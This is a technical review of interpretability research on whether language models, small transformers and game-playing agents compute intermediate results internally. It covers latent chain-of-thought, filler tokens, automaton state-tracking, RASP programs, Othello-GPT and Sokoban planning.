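With latent thoughts, a model can in principle run a chain with more steps than it has layers. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether a small three-layer transformer does so on problems with 2 to 31 steps. They used CODI, which trains one model in two modes. In one mode the model writes out its steps, and in the other it produces a fixed number of latent thoughts, here six. An extra training objective brings the model's state just before the answer in the latent mode closer to its state at that point in the written mode.

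Each problem is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, and so on. The model has to compute

s₁ = x₁, sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means taking the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the results are 3, then 3 · 7 + 1 = 22, then 22 · 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves 39. This is a two-hop problem with one intermediate result, 22.

On two-hop problems, the logit lens assigned the right intermediate result an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 at each of the six latent thoughts, and linear probes came close to certainty. The last input, x₃, could not be read from the latent thoughts. The model apparently copied it directly to the answer position and combined it there with the intermediate result.

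Patching supported this account. Liang and Pan changed x₂ so that the model answered wrongly, then restored the original state at a single position. Restoring it after the second layer at the marker just before the first thought corrected every answer. Restoring it at the first thought corrected about 80% of answers and at the second about 70%, but restoring it at later thoughts corrected none. The result was still readable at those later thoughts, so they could not have told from the readout alone which positions mattered. When they changed x₃ instead, restoring the latent thoughts never helped, while restoring the answer position after the second layer always did.

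With more hops, most of the chain became unreadable:

| Problem | Number of intermediate results | Readable during the latent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hops, mod 50 | 1 | The only one |
| 3 hops, mod 50 | 2 | Both |
| 4 to 31 hops, mod 50 | 3 to 30 | The last one, sometimes the last two |
| Long problems, mod a prime such as 41 | Same as for mod 50 | None |

Adding latent thoughts is not enough to make a model compute a longer chain of results. On 31-hop problems, changing the number of thoughts to anything from 1 to 20 did not reliably lengthen the chain. Six thoughts are clearly too few for 30 results if each holds one, but the chain already broke down at four hops.

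Liang and Pan explain the difference between 50 and prime numbers by how much information each step destroys. Multiplying by 10 mod 50 gives 30 for 3, 8 and 13, so the later steps don't depend on which of them it was. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information this way. With a prime such as 41, no multiplier loses information, so the answer always depends on the whole list. The model's accuracy also dropped sharply for primes.

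The loss of information can make long problems much easier. With mod 50, the answer doesn't depend on anything before the second-last multiple of 5 in the list, provided an even number has also occurred since. As 9 of the 49 possible inputs are multiples of 5, the last eleven or so inputs usually determine the answer, even on a 31-hop problem. But most of the inputs still matter on a four-hop problem, so this doesn't fully explain why the early results are unreadable there.

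The model may compute only the part of a result that it needs for the next step. If the next multiplier is 10, it needs only the current result's remainder after division by 5. A probe for the full value could then fail even though the model works through the steps. A probe for this remainder would be worth training.

To check that the explanation doesn't depend on prime numbers, Liang and Pan replaced the arithmetic with random functions from a fixed list. As before, on long problems, the last intermediate result was readable when some of the functions lost information, and nothing was readable when none did.

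### Are the latent thoughts needed?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied CODI and a similar method, Coconut, which replaces the written steps with latent thoughts one at a time during training. They used both methods on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, with six latent thoughts per problem.

They first ended the latent thoughts early and checked whether the answer changed. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any latent thoughts. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it before their answer settled. The researchers also trained a single model on the same data to answer directly, with written steps and with latent thoughts. In that model, the advantage of latent thoughts over direct answers on the logic puzzles almost disappeared. A chain of readable values in the latent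 thoughts would have been misleading on these puzzles, since the models didn't need the latent thoughts to answer.

On school mathematics problems, the latent thoughts did matter. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the output matrix to a Coconut model's latent thoughts, and the top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two partial results and the answer in the right order.

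To test this on many problems, they searched the ten highest-ranked tokens at each thought for a complete correct solution, in which every number had to come before the result that depends on it. They also allowed numbers from the question as inputs. They found a correct solution for 93% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, and for 65% to 71% with the other three models. For problems the models answered incorrectly, the range was 24% to 36%. Solutions taken from other problems turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, even with five attempts per problem, so the search wasn't flexible enough to find just any solution.

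A second test didn't require the correct solution. Suppose a latent thought's top number is 30, which might come from 10 · 3. If it does, changing Carmen's time per crossword from 10 to 12 minutes should change the number to 36. Dilgren and Wiegreffe made three such changes for each step. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found that 93% of correct answers had a full chain in which every step passed at least one of the three checks, and 67% had one in which every step passed all three. For wrong answers, the share was up to 62 percentage points lower.

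Like a transfer test, this check breaks the link between a value and its correlates. It shows that the value depends on the right inputs in the right way, but not that the model uses the value, because it changes the prompt rather than the internal state. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also warn that both methods train on written solutions, which may be why the chains are so easy to read. Models that learn latent reasoning without such solutions may be harder to interpret.

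### Filler tokens

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that replaced a commercial model's written reasoning with dots and found no benefit. Small transformers could learn to use dots, but only with special training. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) studied a model trained this way, whose task was to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The hidden steps could be recovered with the logit lens from tokens ranked below the top one.

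Brauer and colleagues tested much larger models that had no such training, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights) and Kimi K2 (a trillion). They inserted dots, counting sequences or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer. The table shows accuracy without this filler and with an amount that helped.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
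| Two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, added | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler before the question, which can't hold any information about it, did not help at all.

The system of equations is the most useful task here because the model can't recall the intermediate result. In one example, the prompt gives bec = 50 and cad = 2·bec − 21, and the model has to give 2·cad − 29. The successive steps yield 100, 79, 158 and 129. The prompt also defines variables the model doesn't need.

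The logit lens showed how DeepSeek V3 arranged this chain. Without filler, the values appeared in order at the answer position, from the given number in earlier layers to the answer in later ones. With 25 dots, the values followed the same layer order but were spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the argument that filler adds room for computation without lengthening the chain. Brauer and colleagues caution that the comparison is visual and covers a single task.

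These results also bear on the claim that models process everything with a fixed circuit. In DeepSeek V3, at least, intermediate results of a multi-step problem seem to appear in successive layers of a single pass. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, since they concern different models and Brauer and colleagues did not vary the number of steps. Adding steps to the equations could show whether the later values move to later layers.

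The researchers tested whether the model uses what the dots contain by replacing the dots' cached keys and values with those from another problem. Attention computes these vectors from the state at each position. The key helps determine how much weight other positions give that position, and the value determines what they receive from it. The swap therefore replaces all the information the answer position can get from the dots.

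In the task with one fact, the two problems had the same number to add but different facts. After the swap with 100 dots, the other problem's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model output it in 13% of pairs. For the equations, it rose from rank 236 to rank 15, and the model output it in 6% of pairs. The model may rarely output the other problem's answer because the answer position can still read the original question directly.

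In the task with two facts, the lens read the first number mainly at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Swapping only those 12 had 93% of the effect of swapping all 53, while swapping the other 41 had little effect.

This is good evidence that the model uses the dots, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the intermediate result. If the dots held only a copy of "Mozart", the swap would carry the name across and the model could look up his age at the answer position. Likewise, the dots in the equations could hold copies of the given numbers. Merin removed the copied input from the patch, but Brauer and colleagues did not. The swap also covers every layer at once, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the values in the late layers, where the lens reads them.

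### A decoder without training

Brauer and colleagues also developed a method to read the hidden values without knowing what they are. It has four steps:

- They apply the logit lens to every filler position in the second half of the layers.
- From each token's probability they subtract its average over all problems, which removes tokens that are always common.
- They add up what remains over all positions and layers, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
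- They give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what numbers or things the first model was working with. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

The table gives the share of correctly answered problems in which the intermediate result was among the top two tokens, or among the judge's top two guesses. For two facts, both numbers had to be in the top two.

| Task | DeepSeek V3: tokens alone | With judge | Kimi K2: tokens alone | With judge |
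|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 85% | 94% | – | – |
| Two facts | 35% | 82% | 74% | 90% |
| Letter of a name | 67% | 93% | 62% | 90% |
| System of equations | 82% | 83% | – | – |

Unlike a trained probe, the lens takes its weights from the model's output matrix, so it can't learn something that merely correlates with the value on a set of training problems, or learn to add up copies of the inputs. Its weights are also the same for every format and length, so a failure can't be due to narrow training, as it might be for the probes that Sun and colleagues moved from bare sums to free-form reasoning.

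The equations provide the best evidence that the lens detects more than copies of the input. The computed middle value (79 in the example) was among the top two tokens in 82% of problems, while the given number it came from (50) was there in only 2%. If the dots mainly held copies, we would expect the opposite. Still, copies may be present in a form that the lens can't detect, like the digit in Merin's experiment that could be found only with the minimal-pair probe.

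That limitation applies to computed values too. The lens detects a value only if the state holds it in the same form as an output token, so a negative result is even harder to interpret than for a trained probe. Brauer and colleagues checked whether another lens would find more. They fitted it to the model's response to small changes in its internal state on 100 passages of Wikipedia text, without labels for the hidden values. On the task with two facts, it found the values most clearly in the same layers and positions as the first lens did, and the two lenses' accuracy differed by at most two percentage points. The second lens also outputs tokens, so both would probably miss a value held in another form.

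A readable value can also be a by-product. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers correctly, the sum was among the top two tokens in 22% of problems, compared with 2% when it got the sum wrong. Brauer and colleagues take this as a sign that in the wrong cases the model had found both numbers but failed to add them. This is plausible, since both numbers were at least as readable in those cases. But the sum is also the answer, so finding it before a correct answer could just mean detecting an early form of the output.

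Using a judge again raises the concern that the decoder supplies part of the answer. On problems with two facts, the list often contains the names of chemical elements, and a judge that reads "boron" knows that its atomic number is 5. To test whether this matters, the researchers replaced the two correct numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists with random ones. The judge still identified both correct numbers in 39% of cases, presumably from the names and other numbers. When given only the numbers, it identified both in 36%, about the same as the tokens alone. The 82% therefore depends partly on the judge's own knowledge of chemistry. On the equations, where such knowledge doesn't help, the judge added almost nothing.

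## Tracking a state over longer sequences

Most of the chains in these experiments have only a few steps because the models tend to fail on longer ones. A size shift is more informative if the model can still solve the longer problems. Finite automata are useful for this, since even small transformers can learn to track an automaton's state over a hundred steps.

### What a finite automaton is

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next input:

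qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here qₜ is the state after step t, σₜ is the input at that step and δ is the rule. A simple example is a lamp with one button, which has two states, on and off, and two inputs, "press" and "wait". Pressing switches the lamp to the other state, and waiting leaves it unchanged. If the lamp starts off and the inputs are press, wait, press, press, its states are on, on, off, on. Below, "state" on its own means the automaton's state, while "internal state" still means the vector inside the model.

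Automata suit the transfer test because the researcher can run the rule to get the true state at every step, so every position in a sequence has a correct label for the probe. The researcher can also make sequences of any length without changing the rule or the set of states. A probe for the lamp, for example, has the same two possible answers after 10 steps as after 1,000.

### Exact answers with far fewer layers than steps

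*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton exactly over T steps with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with T. The model therefore doesn't have to follow the step-by-step method the definition suggests, computing the state after step 50 from the state after step 49.

The construction combines inputs without first computing the lamp's state. "Press, press" leaves the lamp as it was and "press, wait" switches it, whether it started on or off. The model can therefore replace each pair of neighbouring inputs with their joint effect, then combine those effects in pairs, and so on. Three rounds cover 8 inputs and seven cover 128.

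For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length. The lamp needs only one layer, in which the attention part counts the presses so far and the feed-forward part determines whether the count is odd or even. But if the state is the order of five objects and the inputs can rearrange them in any way, no fixed number of layers works for all lengths with a transformer of reasonable size, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

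Correct tracking therefore doesn't prove that the model uses a step-by-step chain, and neither does a probe that reads the correct state at every position. In the one-layer solution for the lamp, each position counts all the presses up to that point, so the model doesn't use the state at position 50 to compute the state at position 51. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) found a similar difference in trained networks. Recurrent networks, which update a single internal state token by token, kept one running count, while transformers recomputed the information from the input tokens at each step.

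Only some of these solutions are shallow in the sense used here. Counting the presses involves one intermediate result, however long the sequence is. Combining pairs builds a chain, but its intermediate results are the joint effects of stretches of input, and a probe for the automaton's states is not designed to find these effects.

### How the trained solutions handle new distributions

Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy. The models were trained on at most a million sequences. Even with only two possible inputs at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the models can't have memorised the answers. They date from 2022 and are mainly of historical interest, but their failures are informative.

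For the task equivalent to the lamp, half of the training inputs were presses. A sequence of 100 inputs then has about 50 presses, and one with 80 almost never occurs. When Liu and colleagues changed the share of presses, accuracy fell, and the models made more errors on counts that were rare in training. We would expect this if the model counts presses, because its feed-forward part has to learn separately whether each count is odd or even, and 80 almost never came up in training. A step-by-step solution only needs the rule for what a press does to a lamp that is on or off. The recurrent networks stayed perfectly accurate.

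Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training, partly because the model had not been trained on the later position numbers. Shifting these numbers at random during training helped but wasn't enough. Training the model to write out each state and to favour recent tokens worked, but the written states then form the step-by-step chain, so this success doesn't show that a model can run the chain internally.

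If a probe for "on" or "off" fails on sequences with 80 presses, the model has probably failed there too, but a probe for the count could help locate the error. If the count probe still read 80 while the model gave the wrong state, the model would have counted correctly and gone wrong only in the last step, when it worked out the state from the count.

### Two ways to compose permutations

Liu and colleagues (2022) looked inside their trained models only briefly. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used probes and patching to find out which solution a model had learned. Each input in their task is a permutation, an instruction to rearrange three or five objects, and the model has to give the resulting order after every input. Three objects have 6 possible orders and five have 120. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model,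 on sequences of 100 permutations.

Every permutation can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is odd or even depending on the number of swaps. The parity of the final order is easy to compute because it depends only on how many of the input permutations were odd, just as the lamp's state depends only on the number of presses. For three objects, knowing the parity narrows the answer from six possible orders to three.

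The researchers worked out in advance what probes should find for four possible algorithms:

| Algorithm | What it does | Probe for the order | Probe for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Adds one permutation per layer | Works on sequences one step longer at each layer | Improves at the same rate, or stays poor |
| Parallel | Handles any length in a fixed number of layers | Perfect after those layers | Perfect after those layers |
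| Associative | Combines neighbouring stretches | Works on sequences twice as long at each layer | Improves at the same rate, or stays poor |
| Parity-associative | Finds the parity first, then the rest by combining stretches | Works on sequences twice as long at each layer | Perfect after a few layers |

The trained models consistently fitted one of the last two descriptions. In the parity-associative models, a probe for the order of three objects gave the correct order a probability of about one third at roughly the second layer, as expected if only the parity is available to the probe. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm. That algorithm needs a layer for each permutation, so a 12-layer model could have used it for short sequences but not for 100 permutations.

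The researchers also tested the models by patching. They changed the first permutation so that the final order changed. Then, at one layer, they restored the original internal states from the start of the sequence up to some position and checked whether the original answer came back. If an associative model combines 64 permutations, its last step joins two halves, so just before that step they would have to restore the first 32 positions. One layer earlier they would have to restore only the first 16, then 8, and so on. The associative models showed this pattern, with the required number of positions doubling from one layer to the next.

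The parity-associative models showed it too when the changed permutation had the same parity as the original. When the parity differed, restoration at a range of positions and layers recovered the rest of the answer but left the parity wrong. The last position had already taken in the wrong parity in an early layer, so restoring the earlier positions in later layers could not correct it. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, because it shows that the model computes the two parts of the answer separately and uses both.

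Both types of model were almost perfectly accurate up to a certain length, usually close to that of the training data, and then deteriorated quickly. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy dropped below 98%. This length was the same for the parity and the full order in the associative models, but longer for the parity in the parity-associative models. The associative models tended to generalise better. In a side experiment, five GPT-2 models trained on progressively longer sequences. The two that learned the associative algorithm could extend it from 25 permutations to 50, but the three that learned the parity-associative algorithm could not.

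A size shift could therefore mislead a researcher who probes only for parity. In a parity-associative model, that probe could keep working at lengths where the model can no longer find the order. A probe for the order could instead fail where the model still finds it. At the layer where the model finishes sequences of 16, the probe should fail on sequences of 32, although a probe one layer later might succeed. As with Yu's chains of sums, the researcher has to check neighbouring layers before concluding that the computation has failed.

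Generalising from one trained model to another is also risky, because models sometimes learned different algorithms when only the order of their training data differed. Li and colleagues add that their patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of each algorithm, and that language models may track situations in ordinary text some other way.

### Taking the intermediate results from a program

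Li and colleagues had to devise the candidate algorithms. Another approach starts from a program that solves the task and trains a probe for each of the program's variables. A transformer should plausibly be able to run the program, so researchers use RASP, a small programming language that imitates the parts of a transformer. One RASP operation selects which positions each position attends to, another combines the values at those positions, and the rest work on each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does.

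A program of this kind can, for example, check whether a text has as many opening as closing brackets by counting both types up to each position and comparing the counts. After "(()", the counts are 2 and 1. These counts are the labels for the probes, and the program computes them for a text of any length.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduces RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, and conjectures that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve. It does not claim that a trained model ends up with the program's weights, so whether the model runs anything like the program is a separate question.

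*Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* (2026) addresses that question in models that generalise beyond their training distribution on algorithmic tasks. For several algorithms, linear probes could decode the program's intermediate values from the model's internal state. Interventions showed that the directions the probes found were crucial for high accuracy. The paper concludes that these mechanisms are responsible for the generalisation.

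This shows more than a transferred probe does, because it shows that the model needs the directions in which the values are readable. But accuracy could also fall because the damage affects other information that the model needs and that is held in the same directions. A more convincing test uses the program to predict exactly how the output should change.

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, did this for a small transformer that adds 1 to a binary number. Their program, written in another variant of RASP, computes three values for each bit of the answer:

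- **The old bit** is the bit at the same place in the input.
- **The carry** is 1 if all the bits to its right are 1, and 0 otherwise.
- **The new bit** is the XOR of the old bit and the carry.

For 1011, the carries are 0, 1, 1 and 1 from left to right, so the answer is 1100. The second bit from the left is 0 and the carry into it is 1, so the new bit is 1. In 1010, the carry into the second bit is 0. If the model runs the program, replacing only this carry in 1011 with the one from 1010 should change the second bit of the answer from 1 to 0.

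Lu and colleagues searched for directions in the internal state where such swaps had the predicted effect. On held-out pairs of numbers, the output matched the prediction in 98% of swaps for the old bit, 96% for the carry and 97% for the new bit, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the search favours whichever directions work best, they repeated it with deliberately wrong programs, and the output then matched the prediction no more often than chance.

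Early in training, the model memorised the training examples, and the swaps matched the program no better than chance. The match rose above 95% just as the model began to solve new examples. This is good evidence that the intermediate results and the ability to solve new problems appeared together, although the new problems had the same number of bits as the training examples.

The carry also shows how a model can use real intermediate results without following the same sequence of steps as a person. On paper, we carry from right to left, one bit at a time. The program instead checks all the bits to the right at once, so it takes the same number of steps for 4 bits as for 40.

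### Longer inputs don't require longer chains

A model can generalise to longer inputs while using a fixed number of steps. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote trained models as RASP programs and used interventions to find a small part that was sufficient for the task. For small transformers that generalise to longer inputs, this often produced a simple program. In an account under the same title, Bakalova (2026) describes a model that checks whether brackets balance by counting symbols in a histogram rather than working through a step-by-step chain.

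There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) summarises results on C-RASP, a counting variant of the language. If a C-RASP program can solve a task, an idealised form of training finds a solution that also works on longer inputs, but this isn't guaranteed for real training.

Counting probably causes less trouble here than it did on the lamp because the model only has to find out which of two counts is larger. The same weights can do this for 8 and 5 as for 800 and 500. The lamp requires the model to tell odd from even, so it has to treat every count differently from its neighbours, including counts it has never seen.

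When a task can be solved by counting, a probe's success on longer sequences is weak evidence that the model computes the state step by step. The evidence is stronger when the order of the inputs matters, provided the researcher knows how well a method that ignores order could do.

### A login page and the order-blind ceiling

A forum post from 2026 calculates this limit for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with no special training on the task. The post's automaton represents a login page where a user can always read but can write only when logged in. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count of failures. The automaton has six states: logged in, locked, logged out with zero, one or two failures, and "rule broken", which is also permanent.

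The model read about 4,000 artificial sessions that never mention the state. The third failed login produces the same error message as the first two. A linear probe on layer 18 identified the state correctly in 88.6% of cases, compared with 76.9% for a classifier given only the session text and 20% for always choosing the most common state. The probe was more accurate at layer 4, but a control with meaningless labels that depended on the wording suggested that probes in the early layers were partly memorising templates.

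**The order-blind ceiling.** The total of 88.6% includes many easy cases, where the order of events doesn't matter. For example, an account with only three failed logins is always locked. But after a login and a logout, the user's state depends on which came last. The post therefore looks separately at positions where the same events could lead to different states.

A method that ignores the order has to give the same answer every time it sees the same collection. Its best strategy is to choose the state that most often goes with that collection, so its accuracy can be at most

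ceiling = Σ P(b) · max P(q | b)

where the sum is over all collections of events b, and the maximum is over the states q. If 60% of the sessions with one login and one logout end with the user logged in, for example, the best possible accuracy on those sessions is 60%. In the post's data, the ceiling for all the ambiguous positions was 60.4%.

The probe scored 80.8% on those positions, so the internal state must contain information about the order of events. Merin's copy ceiling applies only to linear probes, but the order-blind ceiling applies to every method that ignores order, however complicated. It is useless for the lamp, though, because the number of presses always determines the lamp's state, which makes the ceiling 100%.

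Beating the ceiling doesn't prove that the model updates the state at every event. The model could just look up the most recent login or logout, which depends on the order but takes only one step of attention. Liu and colleagues show that one layer is enough for this kind of resettable memory. A stricter ceiling would also give the order-blind method the latest login or logout.

### Two failures or three?

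The probe was weakest at counting. On ambiguous positions where the account either had two failures or was locked, it identified the correct state 50.8% of the time, and probes at other layers did not do meaningfully better. In a second set of sessions, which were worded differently and began with the rules, it was correct 56% of the time.

The errors also depended on how long ago the last failed login was. The probe correctly classified "two failures" 82% of the time immediately after that login. This fell to 34% after two to four irrelevant turns and to 10% after five to eight, mostly because the probe predicted "locked" instead. Accuracy on accounts that really were locked rose from 59% to as much as 96%. The post interprets this as the model becoming more certain that the account is locked.

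A simpler explanation is possible. A locked account stays locked for the rest of the session, while the "two failures" state ends at the next login or logout. A probe that can detect how much time has passed, but not the count, may therefore do better by predicting "locked" long after the last failed attempt.

A probe can make an error because the internal state encodes the wrong count, or because the state encodes no count and the probe's output is arbitrary. The probe's confidence doesn't help distinguish these cases, since it was 79% to 93% on the errors. The post's author therefore ran a split-half check, training two new probes on separate halves of the sessions and comparing them at the positions where the original probe had been wrong. If the internal state clearly encoded "locked", both probes should output "locked". If it encoded no count, their outputs should depend more on chance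 differences in their training data.

The two probes agreed in only 34% of these cases. Among the 29 pairs of states that the original probe had confused, the highest agreement was 62%. The author concludes that the model had not kept a wrong count and that the probe was guessing.

The check is quick and worth doing, but this conclusion is too strong. Two probes guessing at random between two states would agree half the time, so 34% agreement is hard to interpret without calculating what guessing would give on these selected cases. It is also hard to reconcile with the drift towards "locked", which should make the probes agree whether it comes from the model or from a correlate in the data. High agreement would not have proved a model error either, because both halves of the data contain the same correlates.

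The author also concludes that the model doesn't store the distinction at all, but a probe can fail even when the model does store it. Merin's standard probes mostly missed a copied digit in the same model, although comparing minimal pairs revealed it. A similar test here would compare sessions that differ only in whether one login attempt failed. The post reports no patching, so it is also unclear whether the model uses the states that the probe can read.

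## Board games: unseen positions and larger puzzles

As with automata, a short program can work out the true state of a board game after every move, so every probe has a correct label. Researchers can also make a problem clearly new by using positions that never came up in training, as in experiments with Othello, or a larger board, as with the puzzle game Sokoban. In chess, they have mainly looked for positions where a quick guess gives the wrong move.

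### Othello: games and boards outside the training data

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. Each move was a single token that named a square, and the network had to predict a legal next move. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. Later work on Othello builds on this experiment's design.

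After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether it had memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

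This test evaluates the network's moves, not a probe. Some boards in the new games may also have appeared in the training games, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers split the internal states at random into training and test sets for the probes, so the probes' scores don't measure transfer. The table shows the lowest error at any layer for probes that classify a square as empty, black or white.

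| Probe | Untrained network | Network trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (two layers) | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" gives an error of 47%. A probe can do much better using only copies of the moves, since a square has a disc if it was one of the four starting squares or a player has moved there. A probe that identified every empty square correctly and guessed the colours of the discs would have an error of about 23.5%, and the linear probe did only slightly better.

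The nonlinear probe did far better. It is unlikely to have done most of the computation of the colours itself, because the same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, whose states also contain traces of the moves. However, the trained network may hold the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

The linear probe failed because of how the researchers had labelled the discs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe could read the board from the same network if the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of "black" and "white". A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Its colour is therefore an XOR-type combination of ownership and turn, which a linear probe can't compute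 from the two separately. The network had computed the board, but it represented the discs by ownership instead of colour.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses its internal board state to predict moves. They chose a square and adjusted the internal state until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They did this at the latest move, in layer 4 and every later layer, because the later layers would otherwise restore information about the old board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted the legal moves that were missing and the illegal moves that were included.

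With its state edited to encode an altered board, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board on 1,000 boards that legal play could reach, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that legal play could never reach, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. Boards of the second kind can't have appeared in training. The network's later layers therefore apply something like the rules of the game to whatever board the state encodes, and the directions the probe found still represent the same features on boards far from the training data.

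### A board computed by many local rules

A network can succeed on impossible boards without a general procedure. Whether a move is legal depends only on the straight lines through its square. There are at most eight directions, each with at most six patterns that make the move legal: one to six of the opponent's discs in a row, followed by one of the player's own. For 60 squares, that makes fewer than 60 × 8 × 6 = 2,880 rules. A network that had learned each rule separately would be right on every board, including impossible ones.

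A 2024 forum post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, suggests that the network computes the board itself in a similar way. Its evidence indicates that Othello-GPT uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. The evidence doesn't rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm, but the post concludes that it probably has only the rules. A later post, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, defines such rules precisely. Each one checks whether a certain number of discs of one colour lie in a given direction before a disc of the other colour.

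Local rules would also explain the result with the missing opening. A pattern such as two white discs between two black ones occurs both in games that begin with C5 and in games that don't, so a rule learned from one set works in the other. Leaving out a quarter of all games probably removed very few of these patterns from training.

A person would work out the board after the first move, then after the second, and so on. Othello-GPT can't do this one move per layer, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. If the post is right, it computes the board in a shallow way, with many calculations in parallel, much as some language models seem to add with a bag of heuristics. The board is still an intermediate result, because the network computes it from the moves and then uses it to find legal moves.

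One reader of the 2024 post argued that heuristics, with attention to combine information across moves, may be close to the best that this architecture can do. That seems plausible, since local rules that cover every case give the right answer as reliably as any other solution.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned to play, and their internal board features were very similar. The researchers consider this much stronger evidence that such models form a representation of the board. It also makes the earlier result less likely to be a peculiarity of one small network. But the similarity doesn't show how each model computes these features.

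A larger board would be a harder test, because a rule for one part of an 8×8 board doesn't automatically apply to squares outside it. Othello-GPT has one token for each of the 60 squares where players can move and none for any other squares, so it can't be tested on a larger board.

### Sokoban: reading a plan from each square

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single bad push can make a level impossible to solve. It therefore helps to work out a route before moving.

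The networks studied here are DRC agents, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. They learn by trial and error and have no built-in model of what each move will do. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. The layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every square and its neighbours. They are also recurrent, so each tick starts from the result of the previous one. Each layer has a separate vector of 32 numbers for each square, and this vector corresponds to the internal state at a token position.

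Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to read two things from a square's vector:

- **The planned agent move** is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **The planned box move** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The labels come from what the agent went on to do. Each probe maps 32 numbers to five possible answers, so it has only 160 weights, and it uses the same weights for every square. The answers for all squares form a map of arrows, which usually make connected routes from boxes to targets.

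Bush and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the level instead of the agent's internal state. It did far worse, so the original probes' success did not simply come from working out routes from the layout around a square. Probes that were also given the eight neighbouring squares did hardly any better than those given only one, which shows that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square's position in its internal state.

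The map changes from tick to tick. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they meet. In one level, the first map shows a box being pushed down a short corridor, which would block the agent's way to another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaces the one through the corridor. To measure the improvement, the researchers kept the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate.

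In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar plans in a DRC agent they had trained themselves. Their probe for box moves predicted over 90% of the moves 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. When they made it wait for six steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. The circles seem to give the network time to finish its plan.

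### Changing the plan

Both teams changed the plans to test whether the agents use them. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the first square of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

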